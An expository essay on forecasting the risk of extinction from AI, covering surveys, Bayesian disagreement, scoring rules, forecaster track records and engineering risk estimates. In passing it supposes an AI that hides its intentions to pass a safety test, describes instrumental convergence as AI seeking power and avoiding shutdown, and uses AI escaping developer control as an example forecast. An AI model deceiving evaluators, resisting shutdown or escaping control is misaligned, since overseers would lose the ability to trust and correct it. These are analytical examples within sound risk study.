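Grace concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. She warns that nobody knows how much of that is literal extinction, and that it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the framing of such surveys promotes the idea of an existential threat. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. The result is therefore unlikely to come from worried researchers responding at a higher rate, though the estimates of people who had hardly thought about the subject may still be poor.

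The 2023 figures were still the human benchmark in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models the same question. The models learned from what people have written about the subject, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems. That shows growing unease, but someone might favour a slowdown whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 30%.

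Other figures that people call p(doom) refer to other events again:

| Who | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| People working on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
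| AI experts, mid-2026, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

An event that kills a tenth of humanity may leave civilisation able to recover, and disempowerment might not kill anyone, so someone could consistently give 0.5% to extinction, 5% to permanent disempowerment and 10% to a catastrophe with mass deaths. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% is more alarming than any of the medians for AI in the table because it is the probability that every human dies within a decade.

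Surveys also differ in who answers them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, using a question close to the first one from the 2023 survey. The median answer was already between 40% and 60% before the event began. People who attend an evening about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the question also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded.

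Researchers who see a 5% chance of AI catastrophe may still feel positive about AI. In a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). Their answers about what worried them most were very different from the headlines about extinction, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The surveys don't contradict each other, since a person can think AI will probably do a lot of good, worry mostly about misinformation, and still see a 5% chance of the worst outcome.

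### One in fifteen million

The tournament's organisers also tested whether the form of the answer matters. When they asked college graduates for a percentage, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead, and first showed them ten examples, such as these:

- 1 in 2, for a fair coin landing tails
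- 1 in 300,000, for being killed by lightning at some point in one's life
- 1 in 10 million, for a random newborn becoming president of the United States

The median answer fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The test changed both the answer format and the examples people saw, so we can't tell which mattered more. People who have to give a percentage may think only of whole numbers from 1 to 99, and examples of very rare events may lower answers in any format. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving some people examples of rare events as percentages and others examples of common events as odds.

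Neither answer seems well considered. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years. People who said 1 in 15 million put humanity's risk more than a thousand times lower than that, even though humanity has nuclear weapons. They also treated extinction as 50 times less likely than their own death by lightning. This is good evidence that most laypeople have no stable number in mind for such events, and that the number they give can come from the wording of the question.

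It is less clear what the result means for experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates greatly, so that the median AI expert might have said 1 in 50,000 instead of a few percent.

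Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this happened in her own survey. Someone who thought the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they also meant something tiny. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. These points make it unlikely that 5% was just a clumsy way of writing "almost zero". But researchers might still not give 5% if they first saw a list of rare events, and only repeating the test with experts could settle that.

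### An 83-fold difference in odds

Bayes' rule can partly explain why people still disagree after discussing the same question for months, which differences in wording and in who answers can't explain. Suppose a sceptic starts with a credence of 0.4% in extinction from AI, close to the superforecasters' median, and a worried person starts with 25%. Their odds are 1 to 249 and 1 to 3, so the worried person's odds are 83 times as high.

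Now they both learn something and agree on its Bayes factor, B. Each multiplies their odds by B:

(B × 1/3) / (B × 1/249) = 249/3 = 83

B cancels, so the worried person's odds are still 83 times higher, however strong the evidence is.

| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.04% | 3.2% | 3 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.4% | 25% | 25 |
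| 10 | 3.9% | 77% | 73 |
| 100 | 29% | 97% | 68 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 99.7% | 20 |

In the row for a factor of 10, the two people interpret the evidence in exactly the same way but end up much further apart in percentage points than they started. Someone looking only at the percentages might conclude that at least one of them was being stubborn. Very strong evidence does bring the percentages together, because both people end up near 100% or near zero, but the ratio of their odds is still 83.

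But this explains only why the gap lasted. According to the table, two people who find shared evidence informative should both change their estimates in the same direction. In the tournament, hardly anyone's estimate changed. Either most of the arguments were already familiar, or people gave the new ones little weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. This makes it less likely than one might expect that AI experts already knew most of the arguments. So Karger and colleagues still have grounds for suspecting that some participants discounted arguments they didn't like.

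People can also disagree about the Bayes factor. Suppose a company tests a new AI system and finds no sign that it deceives its operators. The sceptic thinks this result is half as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and lowers their credence from 0.4% to 0.2%. The worried person thinks a dangerous system would hide its intentions and pass just as often as a safe one, and stays at 25%. The worried person's odds are now 166 times the sceptic's, twice the ratio before the test, even though the result was reassuring and both people followed Bayes' rule.

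### When Bayesians have to converge

Several theorems show that people who start with different priors will eventually agree. Leonard Savage proved a simple version, and the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general one in 1962. For a choice between two hypotheses, convergence needs roughly these conditions:

- Neither person starts with a credence of exactly 0 or 1 in either hypothesis.
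- They see the same evidence and agree on how likely each observation is under each hypothesis.
- The observations would differ if the other hypothesis were true, and they keep coming without limit.

The two friends who threw a drawing pin 1,000 times met similar conditions, and their credences ended up almost equal. Forecasters of extinction do not meet most of these conditions. Seven participants in the tournament gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and if they meant it literally, no evidence could change their minds. The safety test example shows how people can disagree about what an observation means. The evidence is also limited, because nobody would be left to observe anything if AI did cause extinction.

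Even when the theorems apply, they give no estimate of how long agreement will take. Suppose AI is going to cause extinction, and independent warnings arrive one at a time. If each has a Bayes factor of 2, the worried person needs 6 warnings to become more than 95% confident, and the sceptic needs 13. If each has a factor of only 1.1, the numbers rise to 43 and 89. Governments would have to decide what to do long before 89 warnings had arrived.

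Short-run forecasts have provided little evidence about whose forecasts of AI catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 near-term indicators, and that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. If two people give the same probability to an event, its outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster.

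### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesians with a common prior can't "agree to disagree." If their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

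Surprisingly, two people can reach the same credence without showing each other their evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a credence of 10% in a claim, or odds of 1 to 9. Ana privately sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, which takes her to 50%. Ben privately sees independent evidence with a factor of 1/2, which takes him to about 5%. They then tell each other only these percentages. Ben knows that Ana started at 10%, so he can work out that her evidence had a factor of 9, and she can likewise work out his. Each multiplies the original odds by both factors, getting odds of 1 to 2, or about 33%.

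The result differs from the average of 50% and 5%, which is about 28%. If Ana and Ben had each seen separate evidence that raised the odds by a factor of 9, both would have announced 50%, and both should then have moved to 90%. Someone who hears that a forecaster gives a 20% risk of extinction and moves halfway towards it isn't following Aumann's theorem.

Ana and Ben could learn from each other's numbers only because they knew they had started with the same prior. The sceptic at 0.4% and the worried person at 25% started with different priors. If they have seen the same evidence and differ only in those priors, neither learns anything new about AI from hearing the other's number. They can know exactly what the other thinks and still disagree forever without breaking any rule of probability, so the tournament's failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone in it was irrational.

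The forecasters' failure to converge means that at least one of Aumann's conditions failed, and how they should respond to each other's estimates depends on which one. If an expert's 3% rests on technical knowledge that a superforecaster lacks, the superforecaster should move towards it even without understanding the details. If it rests on a more pessimistic starting point, the superforecaster has no such reason to move. If the expert reasons badly, or chose the field because of a fear that came before any evidence, the number deserves less weight. A forecaster who hears "3%" usually can't tell how much of it comes from each of these.

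On Jaynes's view, if two people had shared everything they knew about AI and still disagreed, different priors would not justify the disagreement, and at least one of them must have made a mistake. But nobody has derived the prior that this view requires for extinction from AI, so even someone who holds it can't yet say whether the person who estimates 0.4%, the person who estimates 25%, or both are wrong.

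## Whether skill at such forecasts can be tested

Nobody can yet check whether the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is nearer 0.4% or 25%, but people can check how the forecasters who gave these estimates did on other questions. If those who say 0.4% had a much better record than those who say 25%, that would be a reason to trust their estimate more. This works only if a good record shows skill at forecasting one-off events, and if that skill extends to events that are very rare or decades away.

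### Calibration and scores

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide on which days to take an umbrella. A better forecaster, equally well calibrated, says 90% on 50 of those days, of which 45 are rainy, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are rainy.

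Scoring rules grade probability forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is again zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores.

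| Forecaster | Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Says 90% or 10% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Says 100% or 0% on the same days | 0.10 | minus infinity |

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score if they state their real credence. The rules differ most in how they penalize false certainty. The last forecaster in the table has the same information as the one above, but exaggerates it into certainty and is wrong on 20 days. This hardly affects the Brier score, but it makes the logarithmic score infinitely bad, and no later forecasts can repair it.

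### One-off events a few months away

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the probability that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this story and tests whether numbers carry more information than such phrases. Many intelligence analysts had argued that world politics is too complex for a difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything.

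The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments for a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its probability band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three bands, anything above 67% became 83.3%. If the exact numbers had been false precision, rounding them would not have worsened the scores.

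| Number of equal bands | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like "likely" and "unlikely" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were already tiny, but their median increases of 10%, 55% and 142% are still substantial. On average, a superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

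The forecasters were also well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined three years of the same project and found that people were overconfident by only about 3%, and by 1% if they had an hour of training and worked in teams. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

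This is good evidence that a probability for a one-off event can carry information, but it mostly covers near-term events. The average forecast in Friedman and colleagues' data was made 76 days before the question closed, and they say the data can't show how precise people can be over several years.

The study also provides little evidence about skill with very small probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast below about 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' scores got clearly worse, so their low numbers contained information. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many of them went too close to zero. But forecasters who can tell a 2% event from a 7% event may not be able to tell a 0.1% event from a 1% event.

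### Forecasts over years and decades

Longer-term forecasts have a worse reputation. Before the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, he tracked the predictions of political experts for many years. According to Moore and colleagues' summary of his 2005 results, the experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field did just as well. Moore and colleagues point out that those experts had no training in probability and no prompt feedback. People who forecast extinction can't get prompt feedback either, though they can be trained in probability.

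In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues published a rare test of forecasts over decades. They scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead, on two subjects that change slowly: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which national borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for forecasts about borders. So some people have a little skill at forecasting events up to 25 years ahead, at least on subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

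The 2022 tournament on extinction provides more direct evidence, because 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came about:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
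| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. This would be the Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress only if the rows were independent. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models were improving, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each row alone gives a factor between 2 and 4, and the correct combined factor may not be much higher.

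The experts had no such advantage on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

But neither group's members could beat two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even that didn't beat continuing the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly. Expecting no change is a good rule on such questions. But someone who followed it would never predict human extinction, and would have an excellent record until extinction happened.

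The institute had hoped to use these results to judge the long-range forecasts, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants had views on extinction similar to those of the other participants.

More answers will arrive in 2030, but some of them may not help much. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

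### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts of AI progress one year ahead have sometimes been very accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

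Forecasters did much worse on the most famous problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven of them, the Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, the median expert in *Wave 2* of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, 2025) gave a 10% probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One specialist wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative mathematics at all. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem that year.

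OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, that September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed it.

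The panel's forecast for 2027 will still get a good score. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication in a suitable outlet. A headline such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) doesn't count. A solution published in 2026 therefore can't qualify by the end of 2027, so the answer for that year will be "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either experts or superforecasters, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

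Mayland will deservedly beat the panel on the 2027 question, but by reading the rules carefully rather than by foreseeing what AI could do. Narayanan and Kapoor complain about a related problem in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Under the question's rules, this meant doing well in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant very little for policy.

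If an event that forecasters gave a 5% chance happens, that alone proves little about their skill, since one in twenty such events should happen if they are well calibrated. But forecasts about AI have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, although some experts he consulted deny that anything is wrong with the methods. The forecasts for 2025 were close to what happened, which gives those experts some support.

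How this should affect a forecast of extinction depends on the reasons behind the forecast. Someone who gave 0.4% because they expected AI to advance slowly should now raise that estimate. A proof in mathematics gives much less new information to someone who expected rapid progress all along and gave 0.4% because they thought people would keep control.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that scoring can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They base this on two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a probability of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say we would have to score on the order of a hundred million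 forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F scores better than G.

These numbers depend on a detail of the set-up, which is that F and G forecast different events. Nearly all of the difference between their scores is then luck on ordinary questions, which swamps the tiny difference in skill. (The hundred million leaves out constant factors. With them, the figure is about two billion.)

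Suppose instead that F and G answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do. On the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, they give the same answer and get the same score, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. They differ only on the remaining 1%. On a question where the true probability is 0.1%, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 2.3 if it does. The event happens once in a thousand cases, so F's score on such questions is better by about 0.007 on average.

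The general calculation goes as follows, with ε for G's minimum of 0.01:

1. For a question with true probability p below ε, F gains about ε − p if nothing happens and loses ln(ε/p) if the event happens.
2. Averaged over all values of p between 0 and ε, F's expected gain is ε/4. The variance, which measures the luck involved, is also about ε/4.
3. Only a share ε of all questions fall in this range, so the average gain and the variance per question are both about ε²/4.
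4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4, and its standard deviation is (ε/2)√N.
5. For a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations. This gives √N = 3.29/ε, so N = 10.8/ε².

With ε at 0.01, N is about 108,000. This assumes luck is symmetrical, but F makes many small gains and a few large losses. Allowing for that raises N to roughly 140,000. For the Brier score, N is about 80,000 by the same approximation, instead of a trillion.

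Most of those questions are unnecessary, because F and G differ only on events below 1%. An organiser could ask just 1,100 to 1,400 questions about such rare events, which would be a large but possible project.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If G gives 1% to events that really have a probability of one in a million, then after 300 questions in which none of the events occurs, the Bayes factor against G's figure is about 20. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million equally well would take about 30,000 such questions.

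Of the 1,100 rare events, only five or six would be likely to happen, so F's lead would depend on those few. If one war or financial crash caused several of them, the organiser would need many more questions. Real forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, and their other mistakes would make the comparison noisier. The Good Judgment data included only 380 questions of any kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. This is the hardest problem, and adding more questions can't solve it, because the test would still only show who is good at judging events like rare coups, bank failures and dam collapses. A person who was right about a thousand rare events would deserve more trust about extinction than someone who had been wrong about them, but how much more is a matter of judgment.

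### Predicting other forecasters

Researchers have proposed several ways to grade forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn points for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. If they can't consult each other and expect everyone to work hard, they should do best by predicting that the others will land on whatever they themselves think is most likely true.

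Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings. When forecasters estimated the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction, because there is much less evidence to work through than there was for Covid, and anyone can now look up the median forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

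Suppose a superforecaster studies AI for a month and concludes that the risk is 10%, but knows that the last group of superforecasters had a median of 0.38%. If their score depends on matching the next group, they will probably score best by reporting something close to 0.38%, whatever they have learned. Reciprocal scoring can give people a reason to research a question when there is evidence to find, but it can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

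### Questions along the way

Another approach is to forecast events that will be settled soon and that bear on the distant one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that an AI system will escape its developers' control and cause serious damage by 2030. They put the risk of extinction at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't. Their overall figure should then be:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

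A conditional tree extends this by adding further questions to each branch. It shows which events would change someone's mind, and part of it can be scored in 2030, when everyone will know whether the 20% event happened. If a worried person had given the event a 40% chance and a sceptic 2%, its occurrence would favour the worried person by a factor of 20.

The 30% and the 5% are still untested, since they describe the step from a serious incident to extinction, which is where optimists and pessimists on the expert panel disagreed. A worried forecaster who was repeatedly more accurate about the earlier steps would have shown a better understanding of AI, and that should make their forecast of extinction somewhat more credible. But a sceptic could consistently accept all those results and still expect governments to intervene before a disaster grew large enough to kill everyone.

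Good intermediate questions are also hard to find. Shortly before the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues listed "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one reason tournaments are poorly suited to extinction risk. The later study of 22 people who disagreed about AI supported their claim.

Computer games may offer a way to practise. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. A researcher can replay a saved game many times from the same point and count how often each outcome occurs. An event that would be unique in real history then has a measurable frequency, so the researcher could check whether a forecast of 0.1% was too high. They can also change a single decision and see what difference it makes. Skill at forecasting disasters in a game is weak evidence of skill at forecasting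 real ones, for the reason given earlier.

### Checks that need no outcome

Coherence can be tested at once. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a benchmark that puts logically related questions to AI systems and checks whether the answers fit together. The conditions include these:

- The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%. The person who gave 60% to rain and 60% to no rain failed this one.
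- Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.
- If one event implies another, the first can't be more probable. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100.
- The probabilities of A and B must add up to the same total as those of "A or B" and "A and B". Someone who gives 8% to an AI catastrophe, 5% to an engineered pandemic and 10% to at least one of them has to give 3% to both.

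Such checks work as well for hard-to-test events as for the weather, and they find mistakes. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of catastrophe was higher for loss of control than for AI in general. Anyone who gave both of those answers would fail the third check.

Badly failing the consistency checks is a good reason to distrust a forecaster's numbers, but passing them is much weaker evidence in the numbers' favour. The sceptic at 0.4% and the worried person at 25% can both answer every related question consistently, so the checks can help each of them remove inconsistencies from their views without bringing their estimates any closer together.

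### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were modestly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

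The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so a statistical adjustment has to account for the gap. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, objects to this gap in *Not So Fast*. Dominus (2026) makes a different criticism in *The Copier Line*. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August 2026, human or machine, none had clearly beaten the price they were given, after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

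A separate contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Together, these results make it hard to dispute that people and AI systems are about equally good at forecasting ordinary questions.

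It is less clear how good AI systems are at the kinds of forecasts needed to predict extinction. According to Alexander, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts he spoke to think the systems have improved since but are still behind the top superforecasters. Like humans, AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI.

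The great advantage of AI systems is that they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. An organiser who wanted to know whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks would struggle to get a person to answer 1,100 questions about rare events, but could easily get an AI system to do it. Forecasts of past events could be scored immediately, but the system may already have learned how those events turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting based on old questions, partly for this reason. The organiser would therefore have to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes.

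## How calculated probabilities of disasters have fared

Engineers and scientists sometimes calculate the probability of a disaster instead of asking people to judge it. They list the ways a machine can fail and combine their probabilities, or work out what share of an asteroid's possible orbits would hit the Earth. These figures seem more reliable than a forecaster's credence, and enough has happened since to check a few of them.

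### Two losses in 135 flights

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates within NASA of the probability of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

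According to Orbital Radar's *Space Shuttle*, the fleet flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The probability of two losses and 133 safe flights, in a given order, is:

- at 1 in 100: 0.01² × 0.99¹³³, or about 2.6 in 100,000
- at 1 in 100,000: 0.00001² × 0.99999¹³³, or about 1 in 10 billion

Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 260,000 in favour of the engineers' figure. Someone who first thought the managers' figure was a thousand times more likely to be right than the engineers' should have ended up favouring the engineers' figure by about 260 to 1.

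This comparison favors the engineers a little, because Feynman reported their figures after the first loss, which may have made them more pessimistic. The 110 flights after Challenger, with one loss, are a better test. They give a Bayes factor of 1,000 × (0.99/0.99999)¹⁰⁹, or about 335, which is still strong evidence for the engineers' figures.

Before the accident, officials had treated each successful flight as a sign that the next would be safe. But 24 safe flights are only 1.3 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000 as if it is 1 in 100, so they hardly supported the managers' figure. Feynman compared the reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Some flights had also produced warnings, because hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had never meant these seals to erode. On one flight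 the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and officials said they had a safety factor of three because a ring in tests had failed only when cut to a full radius.

A simple count gave a better estimate. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. Some engineers were optimistic too. Those at the manufacturer of the Shuttle's main engines estimated the engines' failure probability at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated it at 1 in 300.

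The Bayes factor shows only that 1 in 100 was a much better estimate than 1 in 100,000, and the true risk may have been higher than either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell mainly after the two accidents, once engineers knew what to fix. The recalculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. If the risk stayed at that level, NASA had only a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. Even so, the record of the first 25 flights, including the loss, is slightly more likely at 1 in 12 than at 1 in 100, because 25 flights are too few to distinguish between risks that differ eightfold.

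### What the reactor study left out

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that even a detailed risk analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the real risk. Such analyses add up the risks of the accidents that engineers have thought of. The Shuttle's worst problems were its booster seals and falling insulating foam. NASA didn't appreciate how dangerous these were until each had destroyed a spacecraft, although engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned about the seals before Challenger's last flight.

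Nuclear power has a similar record. The Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s was the first full analysis of this type, and it calculated that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. At the calculated rate, the expected number of core-melt accidents was 0.75, but there were three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The probability of three or more at that rate is about 4%.

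The actual rate was therefore about four times the calculated one. The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors, while only one of the three accidents happened in the United States and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design. On the other hand, Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments that would have shown them what was happening, which the study hadn't allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that analysts didn't yet model. Only Fukushima resulted from a danger that Benjamin and colleagues regard as known, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. Most of the study's error therefore came from leaving out dangers, since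 its calculation did fairly well for those it included.

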